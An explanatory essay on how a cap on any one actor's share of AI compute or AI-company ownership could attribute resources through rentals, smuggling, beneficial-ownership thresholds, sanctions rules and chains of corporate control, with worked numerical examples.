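# Counting Allies, Proxies and AI Agents Toward One Actor's Share of Power

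## Why a cap on power needs rules for counting

A power cap is a rule that no single actor, whether a state, a company or a person, may hold more than a set fraction of some measured total. The total might be the shares of one AI company, the votes in an international body, or the world's compute, which is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Interest in such caps comes from the worry that advanced AI could let a very small group dominate everyone else. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme case, where AI gives a single actor or a small group enough power to disempower most people in a way that nobody can later contest or reverse. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so a cap has to limit something countable, such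 as chips, shares or votes.

Most proposed limits on AI differ from a cap on power. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, describes an international regime in which states would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute and move all chip clusters over a certain size into monitored data centres. Inspectors under that regime would have to find out how large a training run is. Under a power cap, they would also have to find out whose it is, which is usually harder. This requires an attribution rule, which determines how much of a resource counts toward each actor's total.

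### Caps that people have proposed or enacted

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) should be developed by companies whose shares people all over the world can buy. His main example is a single American firm, "AGI Corp". Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the firm's property rights, and would offer rival states a stake in the project as an alternative to racing against it. Foreign governments and their citizens could therefore buy shares, "perhaps up to some high limit, such as 20% for any single country".

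The 20% limit appears only in a parenthesis in a list of example features, so it should not be given much weight. As worded, it applies to foreign holders but not to investors from the host country. The limit also covers shares, not votes, and Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares belonged to the top class and the rest to the lowest, the owners of that 1% would cast about 91% of the votes. A country could then hold its full 20% in lowest-class shares and cast only about 2% of the votes.

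Other authors propose caps without a number. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss "balance of power guarantees", by which major states would assure one another that none will get too far ahead in AI. One version caps the total data-centre compute a state may deploy. They think this cap could be enforced by tracking chips through the supply chain. They leave the level to negotiation and expect agreement to be difficult. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* has the related aim of preventing any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence.

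The nearest things to a power cap in existing law are American export rules for AI chips. Under the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, a large cloud company with blanket permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. It could place at most a quarter outside a top tier of trusted countries, and at most 7% in any one second-tier country. The US government has since rescinded the rule, as CNAS, a Washington security think tank, notes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) later set a narrower limit. To have a licence for certain chips considered case by case, an exporter must certify that shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States. This limits China to at most a third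 of the two countries' combined purchases. CNAS (2026) assumed that Nvidia sold two million H200 chips, 85% of them to American customers, and calculated a ceiling of 850,000 H200s for China.

### Words for whose power it is

The vocabulary for counting comes mostly from ordinary business. A *principal* is the person, company or state on whose behalf someone else acts. For example, a homeowner who hires an estate agent to sell a house is the agent's principal. A *nominee* holds an asset in its own name for someone else, such as a lawyer whose name is on the deed of a flat that a client paid for. The *beneficial owner* is the person who ultimately owns or controls the asset, whatever name is on the register. If a savings account is in a grandmother's name, but her grandson put in all the money and he alone decides when to withdraw it, the grandson is the beneficial owner.

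*Control* is the ability to decide what another entity does, whether through votes, contracts, vetoes or that entity's dependence. A fast-food chain can set a franchise restaurant's menu, suppliers and opening hours without owning any part of the restaurant.

The last two terms concern how much to add. Suppose two sisters own a bakery with ten ovens, and the elder owns 60% of it and the younger 40%. *Full attribution* adds all of an entity's resources to the total of whoever passes the ownership or control test, so the elder sister has ten ovens and the younger has none. *Proportional attribution* adds only each owner's share, so the elder has six and the younger has four.

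### What the proposals leave open

No published proposal for a power cap appears to contain a full attribution rule. Bostrom gives part of one by naming governments and their citizens together, which suggests adding the holdings of a country's private investors to its government's. He also notes that people in countries unfriendly to the United States can already gain diluted exposure to private AI firms through listed investors such as SoftBank and BlackRock. He does not say how to count such indirect stakes, or how to treat nominees and allies. Version 1.11 of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, from August 2025, adds a note on "golden shares", which give their holder a veto, but no counting rule.

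The gap matters even when every holding is disclosed. A country's government might own 12% of AGI Corp, and its citizens another 5% directly. A fund registered abroad owns 8%, and investors from the same country hold half of that fund and choose its manager. Counting only the government gives 12%, and adding the citizens gives 17%. Adding the fund's stake in proportion to those investors' ownership brings the total to 21%, and adding the whole stake brings it to 25%. The country complies with a 20% limit under the first two counts and breaks it under the last two.

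Whether anyone exceeds a cap can depend on whether it applies to countries or companies. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Stead and Hobbs report that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of the total. If a treaty capped each country's share at 25%, the United States would be at about three times the limit. If the same cap applied to companies instead, the three firms would average somewhat over 22%, and all of them might comply.

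The export rules contain part of an attribution rule. The diffusion rule sorted companies by the location of their own headquarters or their ultimate parent's, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The 2026 rule also treats a firm outside China as Chinese for licensing purposes if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, and it requires exporters to list certain remote users of the chips. But the 50% figure counts shipments by destination, so it leaves out chips that a Chinese company rents in a third country. A headquarters test is easy to apply and catches ordinary subsidiaries, but it misses a nominee whose papers show a parent somewhere else, or an independent firm that takes instructions under a contract.

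### The splitting argument

If a cap applies to each named holder separately, an actor can evade it by putting part of its power under another name, such as that of a shell company, a friendly state or an AI agent. Suppose the limit is 25% of the world's compute and one actor holds 40%. If it registers a second company and transfers half of its chips there, the register shows two companies at 20% each, even though the same people still give the orders. With four companies at 25% each, one principal could hold all the compute in the world without a recorded violation.

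One part of the diffusion rule allowed shipments of up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip output, per calendar year to any "individual ultimate consignee", according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. On its own, a limit per recipient gives a buyer with ten recipients ten allowances. Only a further rule that adds related recipients together can prevent that.

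*Native Ethereum Delegation (NED)*, a 2026 post on Ethereum's research forum, gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a cleverer formula could make splitting pointless. Ethereum is a blockchain whose operators gain voting weight by locking up money, called their "stake", and one person can run any number of operators under different identities. An earlier version of the proposal charged large operators progressively more. Any charge that rises faster than size gives operators a reason to split. If the charge is the square of the stake, an operator with 40 units pays 1,600, while two operators with 20 units each pay 800 in total. A charge that rises more slowly than size removes the incentive to split but favours large operators.

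For splitting to make no difference at all, a rule g has to treat the whole exactly as it treats the sum of the parts:

g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b)

Rules with this property are called additive, and under mild assumptions (for example, that g is continuous or never falls as size rises) the only ones are straight lines, g(a) = ua for some constant u. This is an old result, as noted in the post. A cap can be treated as a penalty that is zero up to a 25% share and positive above it. Such a rule is not additive, because an actor at 40% is penalized but two actors at 20% are not. An additive rule, such as a flat tax on every chip, removes the advantage of splitting but doesn't hold anyone below a particular level. Changing the shape of the penalty curve can't achieve both goals. An authority can achieve both only if it can see which identities belong together, and for that it needs an attribution rule.

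The same post offers a partial way round this problem. Its proposed scheme would give operators extra voting weight in proportion to their own stake, while limiting how much this can strengthen any hidden group. Suppose the existing stake is 100 units, operators with 80 of them join, and the scheme hands out another 80. A hidden group with 30 units, all of them in the scheme, receives 30 more, so its share rises from 30% to 33.3% (60 of 180 units). Without knowing who the group's members are, the designers can guarantee that its share grows no further. A body that allocated newly made AI chips might borrow the idea, but the guarantee would cover only the chips it allocated. According to the post itself, the mechanism does not solve hidden beneficial ownership of the stake people already have, and a power cap has to deal with existing holdings from the first day.

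### Why possible coalitions cannot count

Despite the splitting argument, a cap would not work if it applied to the combined share of every group of parties that could conceivably cooperate. All shares sum to 100%, so some possible group would exceed any cap below 100%. If five unrelated actors hold 20% each and the cap is 25%, all 26 possible groups of two or more exceed it. Every actor belongs to the group of all five, which holds 100%, so everyone would always be in breach, even after a sale or break-up.

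So an attribution rule has to count existing ties, such as ownership, a contract, an agreement or a standing dependence, but not ties that are merely possible. A set of actors whose resources the rule adds together is a *bloc*. Excluding possible coalitions is also desirable in itself, because weaker parties need to be able to combine against a strong one. One of the protections Bostrom suggests for foreign investors depends on their being able to do so. A set of countries would hold cryptographic keys to the company's data centres, so that any two-thirds of them, such as six out of nine, could halt the data centres together but no country could do so alone. Existing ties still matter here, because a country that already directed five of the other eight could halt the data centres by itself.

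It is not always clear whether several organizations should count as one actor. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three fund managers that invest other people's savings, together control about 25% of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. They would be right at a 25% cap if counted as one actor, but would average about 8% each if counted separately. If they often vote the same way without an agreement, that is only weak evidence of a tie between them, because similar businesses may have similar interests.

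### Undercounting and overcounting

An attribution rule can leave out resources that an actor commands, or include resources that it does not. Suppose a firm holds 12% of the world's compute, and one of its owners separately holds another 15%. If that owner has 51% of the firm and makes all its decisions, proportional attribution puts the owner's share at about 21%, although it commands 27%. Suppose instead that three owners each hold a third of the firm and any of them can block a decision. If a veto counts as control, full attribution adds the whole 12% to each owner's share. The owner with 15% of its own then has a share of 27% and breaks a 25% cap, although it cannot direct any of the firm's compute without the others' consent.

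Undercounting is more dangerous than overcounting if Stead and Hobbs are right that AI-driven power can entrench itself. An authority that discovers an actor's true total a few years late may no longer be able to act. Until then, everyone else feels reassured because the official figures are too low, and the cap restrains only the actors who report honestly.

Overcounting does harm sooner, and to parties who have done nothing wrong. Firms have to sell assets they never jointly controlled, and small states use up their allowance by working together. Under Bostrom's 20% limit, somebody would have to decide almost immediately whether the European Union is one country or 27. Five members could buy the entire company at 20% each if they were counted separately, but if the EU were counted as one country, German investors could use up the shared allowance and shut out a Portuguese pension fund.

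## Decide whether owning, using or being able to cut off a resource counts

At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle buys the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, and OpenAI uses the machines as a customer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, knows of no ownership stake that OpenAI has in the site. Nvidia designed the chips and decides who can buy the next ones. The US government can bar the export of the chips, and could seize them because they are on American soil.

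One party can own a chip while another uses it and a third can cut it off, so an attribution rule has to specify whose total the chip counts toward. *Owning* a chip means having title to it. *Using* it means having it available for one's own work, whether one owns or rents it. Being able to *cut off* a chip means being able to stop someone else from using it, even if one can't use it oneself.

### Shares by ownership and by use

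Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). (Epoch converts other chips into H100-equivalents by peak calculating speed.) Its companion release, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates how much compute the leading developers had available in December 2025. OpenAI had the most, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, with about 1.6 million and Anthropic with about 1.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies.

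The world total can also be counted in two ways, as chips sold or as chips running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of them were running, assuming a three-month delay between sale and operation. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running. The table divides Epoch's medians and 90% ranges by each of the two main totals.

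| What is counted | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, owned | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 25% (21–29%) | 31% (27–37%) |
| Google DeepMind, used | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 8% (5–13%) | 10% (6–16%) |
| OpenAI, used | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 9% (6–11%) | 11% (8–14%) |
| Anthropic, used | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 6% (4–9%) | 7% (5–11%) |
| OpenAI or Anthropic, owned | very little | near 0% | near 0% |

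These ranges and the world totals are both uncertain. An error in estimating chip sales would move Google's figure and the world's in the same direction. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the uncertainty.

The 31% figure for Google is misleading because it counts chips awaiting installation in Google's fleet but not in the world total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that 3.42 million of Google's H100-equivalents were running (2.62–4.55 million), which is 21% of 16 million. Under a 25% cap, Google could be at, over or under the limit, depending on how its share is calculated. Chips sold are the better measure of ownership, since an owner can install a stored chip within months, but use is better measured by the chips that are running.

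The drop from Google's 25% to DeepMind's 10% also overstates the difference between owning and using, because it compares a company with one of its divisions. Epoch assumes that about half of Google's running fleet serves its cloud business and the rest is for internal use, and that DeepMind uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. Google as a whole uses all of the internal half, including the chips that rank adverts and search results, plus DeepMind's part of the cloud half. That comes to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the running total. A cap on companies should start from the 14%, since Google can move chips from adverts to DeepMind at any time.

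### What counts as use

Epoch counts the chips a developer has available, whether or not they are in use. A cap should do the same, or a company could lower its total by leaving chips idle on the day of the count.

Compute for hosted models is harder to assign. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run other developers' models in their data centres and sell access to them. Epoch uses the developers' accounts to decide whether to count this compute toward the developer. Anthropic pays for the compute behind its hosted models and books all the revenue, so Epoch includes that compute in Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent compute at Microsoft and booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch leaves it out. Including it could increase OpenAI's total by up to about 25% and raise its share of running chips from 11% to nearly 14%.

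That is reasonable for a research estimate, but totals under a legal cap shouldn't depend on bookkeeping that the companies choose. A better test is who can switch the chip to a different task. Epoch notes that a developer may be unable to move hosted compute to research. If so, the cloud company is the user in both cases, and Anthropic's total falls by roughly 10%.

### Counting the same chip twice

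If an authority counts each rented chip toward both the owner's total and the renter's, the shares will add up to more than 100%. The owners' shares of running chips add up to 100% on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic together use 2.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly all rented, and counting these again raises the sum to about 118%, even without including other renters. Some chips would count three times, because Microsoft rents machines from smaller cloud companies and, according to Epoch AI, rents them out to its own customers.

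A cap still works when the shares sum to more than 100%, because the authority compares each actor with the limit separately, but it becomes stricter. If each chip counts once, a 25% cap means that at least four actors must share the world's compute. If every chip were rented and counted twice, the shares would sum to 200% and there would have to be at least eight actors. Scaling the shares back down to 100% would be a mistake, because it would shrink Google's 25% to 21% and let companies make themselves look smaller by leasing chips to one another.

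Within a single actor's total, each chip should count only once:

total = chips owned + chips used − chips both owned and used

DeepMind's 1.6 million chips are already part of Google's 5 million, so adding the two figures would count DeepMind's chips twice. Chips that Google rents from other companies do add to its total. For example, SpaceX agreed to rent Google about 280,000 H100-equivalents from October 2026.

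### Remedies for double counting

The simplest remedy is to assign each chip to one holder. Epoch's ownership data assigns rented chips to the cloud company, and Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) leaves out tenants when it has already counted the operator. But a legal rule that counted only owners would let a developer rent an enormous number of chips and still have a total near zero. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

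An ownership count can also jump merely because a company changes how it pays for chips. Epoch expected Anthropic to receive about 600,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips in 2026, bought rather than rented. At Epoch's rate of 2.3 H100s per chip, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

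The rescinded American diffusion rule had a similar gap. It capped each second-tier country's imports at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, but Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out that a country could get round the cap by partnering with cloud companies vetted by the US government.

Counting only users has the opposite fault of leaving out the owner's power. Since May 2026 Anthropic has rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). A count of users would credit SpaceX with none of this capacity, even though it could take it back in three months. Chips in storage have no user, so the rule would need to assign them to their owner anyway.

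Counting half of each rented chip toward its owner and half toward its renter keeps the total at 100%, but an actor that rented 40% of the world's compute would appear to hold only 20%.

Another remedy is to cap ownership and use separately. Each set of shares then sums to at most 100%, and the public can see who owns the chips and who runs them. But if both caps were 25%, one actor could own 25% of the world's chips, rent them all out, and use a different 25% belonging to others. It would then own or use half the world's compute without breaking either cap. A third limit on the combined total would prevent this, although setting it at 25% too would make the other two redundant.

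An authority could instead accept the overlap and count every chip an actor owns or uses toward that actor's single total. The drawback is that a chip Oracle rents to OpenAI counts toward two companies' caps, while a chip Google owns and runs itself counts toward only one. Cloud companies and AI labs still couldn't get under a cap by merging, because the merged company's total would be at least as large as either partner's was before.

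If undercounting is the more dangerous error, the best default seems to be to count the same resource toward more than one actor. This covers both the owner of a resource and whoever rents it, and most renters are so far below any likely cap that the second count won't affect them. But whoever sets the cap should allow for the double counting, and should not present the resulting shares as if they added up to 100%.

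### Why the power to cut off needs its own limit

Counting chips toward the total of everyone who could cut them off would make a cap unworkable. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If the US government's legal power over those companies counted as holding their chips, the government would exceed any plausible cap even if it used none of them. Nvidia would also have a huge total, because it supplies most of the world's AI chips.

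The power to stop a machine is also different from the power to take it over. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* observes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of chips smuggled into China. This may make the clusters less useful to their holders, but it gives Nvidia no extra compute. By contrast, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, although Fortune (2026) found no such clause in the formal press release. If SpaceX took the machines back, it could train its own models on them. A rule that counts owners as well as users already includes these chips in SpaceX's total.

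Once a government has requisitioned a data centre, it should count as the user. Until then, its ability to do so is better treated as leverage, subject to a separate limit on how much of the world's compute any one party can shut down. This also protects arrangements like Bostrom's shared data-centre keys, because counting the whole data centre toward every key-holder's total would penalize countries for providing a check on the company. Leverage can still affect the main count when a supplier or landlord uses it to give orders, as a cloud company might through its contracts.

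### Chips missing from the count

Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is a total for all Chinese customers, not for the Chinese government, and it excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, or about 3% of the world's stock, were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. In September 2026, Epoch added that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

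Renting is probably the larger omission. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Such deals were legal under American rules as of May 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users can reach about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely (0.6–1.8 million). Adding legal imports, domestic production and smuggling brings its total for China to 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million). ChinaTalk's separate estimate, based on how much compute China's AI companies would need, is also about 2.8 million. The similarity between the two totals is mildly reassuring, though both involve a lot of guesswork.

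ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million is 14% of the 20 million chips sold, with a range from 9% to 24%. Using Epoch's later smuggling figure instead of ChinaTalk's raises the central estimate to about 15%. If a 25% cap treated all Chinese companies as one actor, they would be well below it on the 5% figure but could be close to it at the top of ChinaTalk's range. Hidden chips don't account for all of the difference, because ChinaTalk also includes about 200,000 H100-equivalents from smaller Chinese chipmakers that Epoch does not track.

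The authority should correct for smuggled and rented chips differently. Nvidia's sales figures already include most smuggled chips, so the world total is about right, but those chips are listed under the wrong owner. The authority should move them from that owner's total to China's. Rented chips are listed under the right owner, but the Chinese tenant is missing. Under a rule that accepts overlap, the authority should add these chips to China's total without subtracting them from the owner's.

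Identifying who rents compute requires customer records. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms with headquarters in China, and none would say. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to identify their customers, but it has not taken effect. Without a legal right to those records, an authority could count the compute each actor owns fairly well but would have to guess how much each one uses.

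## Trace ownership through chains of companies

Purchase records may show which company owns a chip, but some of that company's owners are likely to be companies themselves. To reach a person or a government, an authority has to list the company's shareholders, then the shareholders of each one that is a company, and so on. Each chain ends at a person, a government or a firm with no large shareholder. At each link, the authority should record the holder's share of the profits and its share of the votes, which can differ greatly, as Bostrom's three classes of stock illustrate.

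This shows who holds what stake in each company, which the authority still has to turn into totals. Existing law has two well-known thresholds, 25% and 50%, but lawmakers wrote them for other purposes.

### The 25% test

Laws against money laundering require companies to name their beneficial owners, usually with a threshold of 25%. The international standard is a set of recommendations from the intergovernmental body FATF (2012), last amended in June 2026. According to Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24*, the recommendations once gave 25% only as an example, but many countries took it as advice. A later draft made 25% the maximum threshold.

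Under the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, a beneficial owner is a person who owns 25% or more of a company or who controls it. A person can control a company by owning 50% plus one share or by other means, such as the right to appoint most of the board. An indirect owner's stake is calculated by multiplying the stakes along each chain of companies and adding the results. JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* calls the multiplication a significant change.

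A different test applies when a chain mixes majority stakes with smaller ones. Someone who controls a company then counts as an owner of anything in which that company directly holds 25%. Someone with 25% of a company also counts as an owner of whatever that company controls.

The current EU directive is less clear. In October 2022 a law firm asked the European Banking Authority which of three tests to use, and the question is still under review. The first test multiplies the stakes and requires a result above 25%. The second requires only that each link exceed 25%. The third requires a person to hold a majority of a company that itself holds more than 25% of the target. The table applies these tests and the new regulation to a person who owns part of company A, which owns part of company B.

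| Person's stake in A, A's stake in B | Multiplied stake above 25%? | Each link above 25%? | Majority of A, and A above 25% of B? | Owner under the 2027 regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30% | No (9%) | Yes | No | No |
| 60%, 30% | No (18%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30%, 60% | No (18%) | Yes | No | Yes |
| 50%, 50% | No (exactly 25%) | Yes | No | Yes |

The law firm's own example has links of 100%, 100%, 50% and 50%, which also multiply to exactly 25%. The firm argues that real control is "obvious" here and that multiplying makes evasion easy. It is right about evasion, but its claim about control is doubtful, since someone with exactly half the votes can't outvote the other half. The majority test, which the firm considers safer, would miss this case too. According to Deloitte Legal, current practice in Germany forbids multiplying and requires more than 50% at each level.

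These tests identify people but don't determine how much of the company to count toward each of them, so none of them is an attribution rule. Four people with 25% each would all appear on the register. If the company held 20% of the world's compute and full attribution applied to every registered owner, the authority would count that 20% four times.

The register also has gaps that matter for a cap on states' power. Only a human being can be a beneficial owner under the EU regulation, and public bodies are exempt from the duty to identify one. If a company finds no beneficial owner, it gives the details of its senior managers instead. An authority that wanted to know which government controlled a company would have to continue the search itself.

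In the United States, little of the reporting duty remains. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to report anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the end of this duty for American companies and persons, and the deletion of what American persons had already reported. Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that only foreign entities registered to do business in the country still have to report. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the change, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

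The change barely affects the count for Amazon or Oracle, because the Act never applied to large listed companies. It matters more for a small private company that holds chips or a data-centre lease on someone else's behalf.

### The 50 Percent Rule and the Affiliates Rule

American sanctions law uses a higher threshold but adds owners together. The *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. This 50 Percent Rule is based on ownership, not control, so a company that a sanctioned person runs with a 45% stake is not automatically covered. OFAC only urges caution in dealing with such companies and warns that it may sanction them later.

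OFAC counts all of a company's stakes in other companies if sanctioned persons own at least half of that company, and otherwise counts none of them. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* compares this method to a light switch. If a sanctioned person owns 50% of the first company in a chain and each company owns 50% of the next, multiplying the percentages gives that person an economic stake of only 6.25% in the fourth company, but all four are blocked. If the first link is 49% and the rest are 100%, none are blocked.

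The Commerce Department extended this approach to export controls in September 2025. Its Entity List names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Previously, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless the department listed those by name. A listed company could therefore keep buying by setting up a new firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign entity at least half owned by one or more listed entities.

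In the bureau's example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the restrictions apply to C and also to Company D, which C half owns. Smaller stakes are a warning sign that exporters have to investigate. The rule goes further than OFAC's by adding together the stakes of owners from different lists and applying the strictest owner's restrictions. Cleary Trade Watch gives the example of a firm owned 45% by a party on the military end-user list and 10% by a party on the Entity List. The Entity List owner's restrictions apply to the whole firm because they are stricter.

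The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before a notice in the Federal Register suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. In exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China suspended its new export controls on rare earths. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, and the suspension was still in place in early December 2026. If one government can trade away an attribution rule this way, the parties to a power cap would be wise to put their rule in the treaty itself.

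Adding several owners' stakes together makes sense for sanctions, because the government wants to keep all of them out. It would often be wrong under a power cap, because two rivals with 35% and 15% of a company are not one actor. The authority should add owners' stakes only if the owners already belong to the same bloc, for example because the cap applies to countries and both owners are arms of the same government.

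### Proportional ownership along every chain

The two main ways to calculate an actor's total can give very different answers. Suppose X owns 60% of company P and 30% of company Q, P owns another 25% of Q, and each share carries one vote.

Proportional attribution multiplies along each chain and adds the chains together. X owns 30% of Q directly and 60% of P's 25%, which is another 15%:

0.30 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.45

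X's proportional share of Q is therefore 45%.

For hundreds of companies, an authority can do the same calculation with a matrix. Let A be a table of direct stakes in which the entry in row i and column j is the fraction of j that i owns. With the order X, P, Q, it is:

| Owner | X | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying A by itself gives the stakes held through exactly one intermediate company. Here the only non-zero entry in A² is X's 0.15 of Q. A³ gives the stakes through two intermediates, and so on. The sum over chains of every length is

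T = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The final expression is the matrix version of the formula for a geometric series. In this example T shows X with 60% of P and 45% of Q.

Circular holdings cause trouble. Suppose P and Q each own 90% of the other. A chain can now go round the loop any number of times, and the formula gives P a stake in Q of

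0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74

or 474%. The formula also makes P the owner of 426% of itself. The error comes from chains that leave P, return to it and set out again. Dividing P's row by one plus its computed stake in itself removes them, and brings its share of Q back to 4.74 / 5.26, or 90%. If P and Q each owned all of the other, the series would grow without limit and the inverse would not exist.

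Outside owners don't need this correction, because nobody owns a share of them. If R owns the remaining 10% of P and S owns the remaining 10% of Q, the formula gives R about 53% of P and S about 47%, which add up to 100%. This is a reasonable measure of who gets P's profits, but a poor measure of who can direct P's computers, because R may cast only 10% of P's votes.

Long chains have a similar effect. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another, and so on for five links, has a proportional share of 0.51⁵, or about 3.5%, in the last company. But if each majority owner can elect the board below it, the person at the top can direct all of the last company's compute. An actor could stay under a cap on proportional share by adding layers and selling 49% of each to outsiders.

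### The control algorithm

The alternative is to follow majorities of votes instead of fractions of profits. The authority starts with X alone and adds every company in which X has more than half the votes. It then counts X's votes together with those of the companies just added, looks for new majorities, and repeats until it finds none. In symbols, if C₀ contains only X and vᵢⱼ is the share of j's votes that i can cast, each round produces

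Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ { j : Σ vᵢⱼ > ½, summed over every i in Cₖ }

Companies never leave the set, so with n companies, at most n rounds can add to it before the process ends. The order in which the authority checks the companies doesn't affect the result.

In the example, X has 60% of P's votes, so P joins in the first round. Q doesn't join yet because X has only 30% of its votes. In the second round, P's 25% of Q's votes also counts because X can decide how P votes, so the total reaches 55% and Q joins. X thus controls a majority of Q's votes, although its proportional share is 45%.

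Suppose X itself has 8% of the world's compute, P has 5% and Q has 16%.

| Holder | Share of world compute | Counted toward X, proportional | Counted toward X, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| P | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Q | 16% | 7.2% | 16% |
| Total | | 18.2% | 29% |

X is under a 25% cap by the first method but over it by the second. The second method describes X's power better, because X can elect the boards that decide how P and Q use all their chips.

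OFAC's all-or-nothing rule works in almost the same way as this algorithm, but it counts ownership stakes instead of votes. If X were under sanctions, P would be off limits because X holds 60% of it. P's whole 25% stake in Q would then count toward X's total, bringing it to 55%, so Q would be off limits too. Apart from the use of stakes, the main difference is at exactly 50%, because OFAC's test is "50% or more" and the algorithm's is "more than 50%". If a joint venture has two equal owners, a cap with OFAC's test would count the venture's chips toward both, while a cap with the algorithm's test would count them toward nobody above the venture.

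Small sales can change the outcome abruptly. If X reduces its stake in P from 60% to 50%, its proportional share of Q falls only from 45% to 42.5%. Under a strict-majority test, however, X loses control of both P and Q, and its total drops from 29% to 8%. X might still run both companies in practice if the other shares are widely scattered or a contract gives it the right to make decisions, so the algorithm's accuracy depends on the test of control used at each link.

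If two companies, P and Q, each hold 90% of the other and can vote those shares, no outsider can gain a majority of either, and the algorithm finds no owner above them. The authority would then have to treat the pair as a single actor. Some company laws prevent this by restricting who can vote. Delaware, for instance, bars a company from voting shares in its own majority owner, so R, which holds the other 10% of P, would have all the usable votes in P and would control it. The algorithm should therefore count the votes that holders can legally cast, not the number of shares they own.

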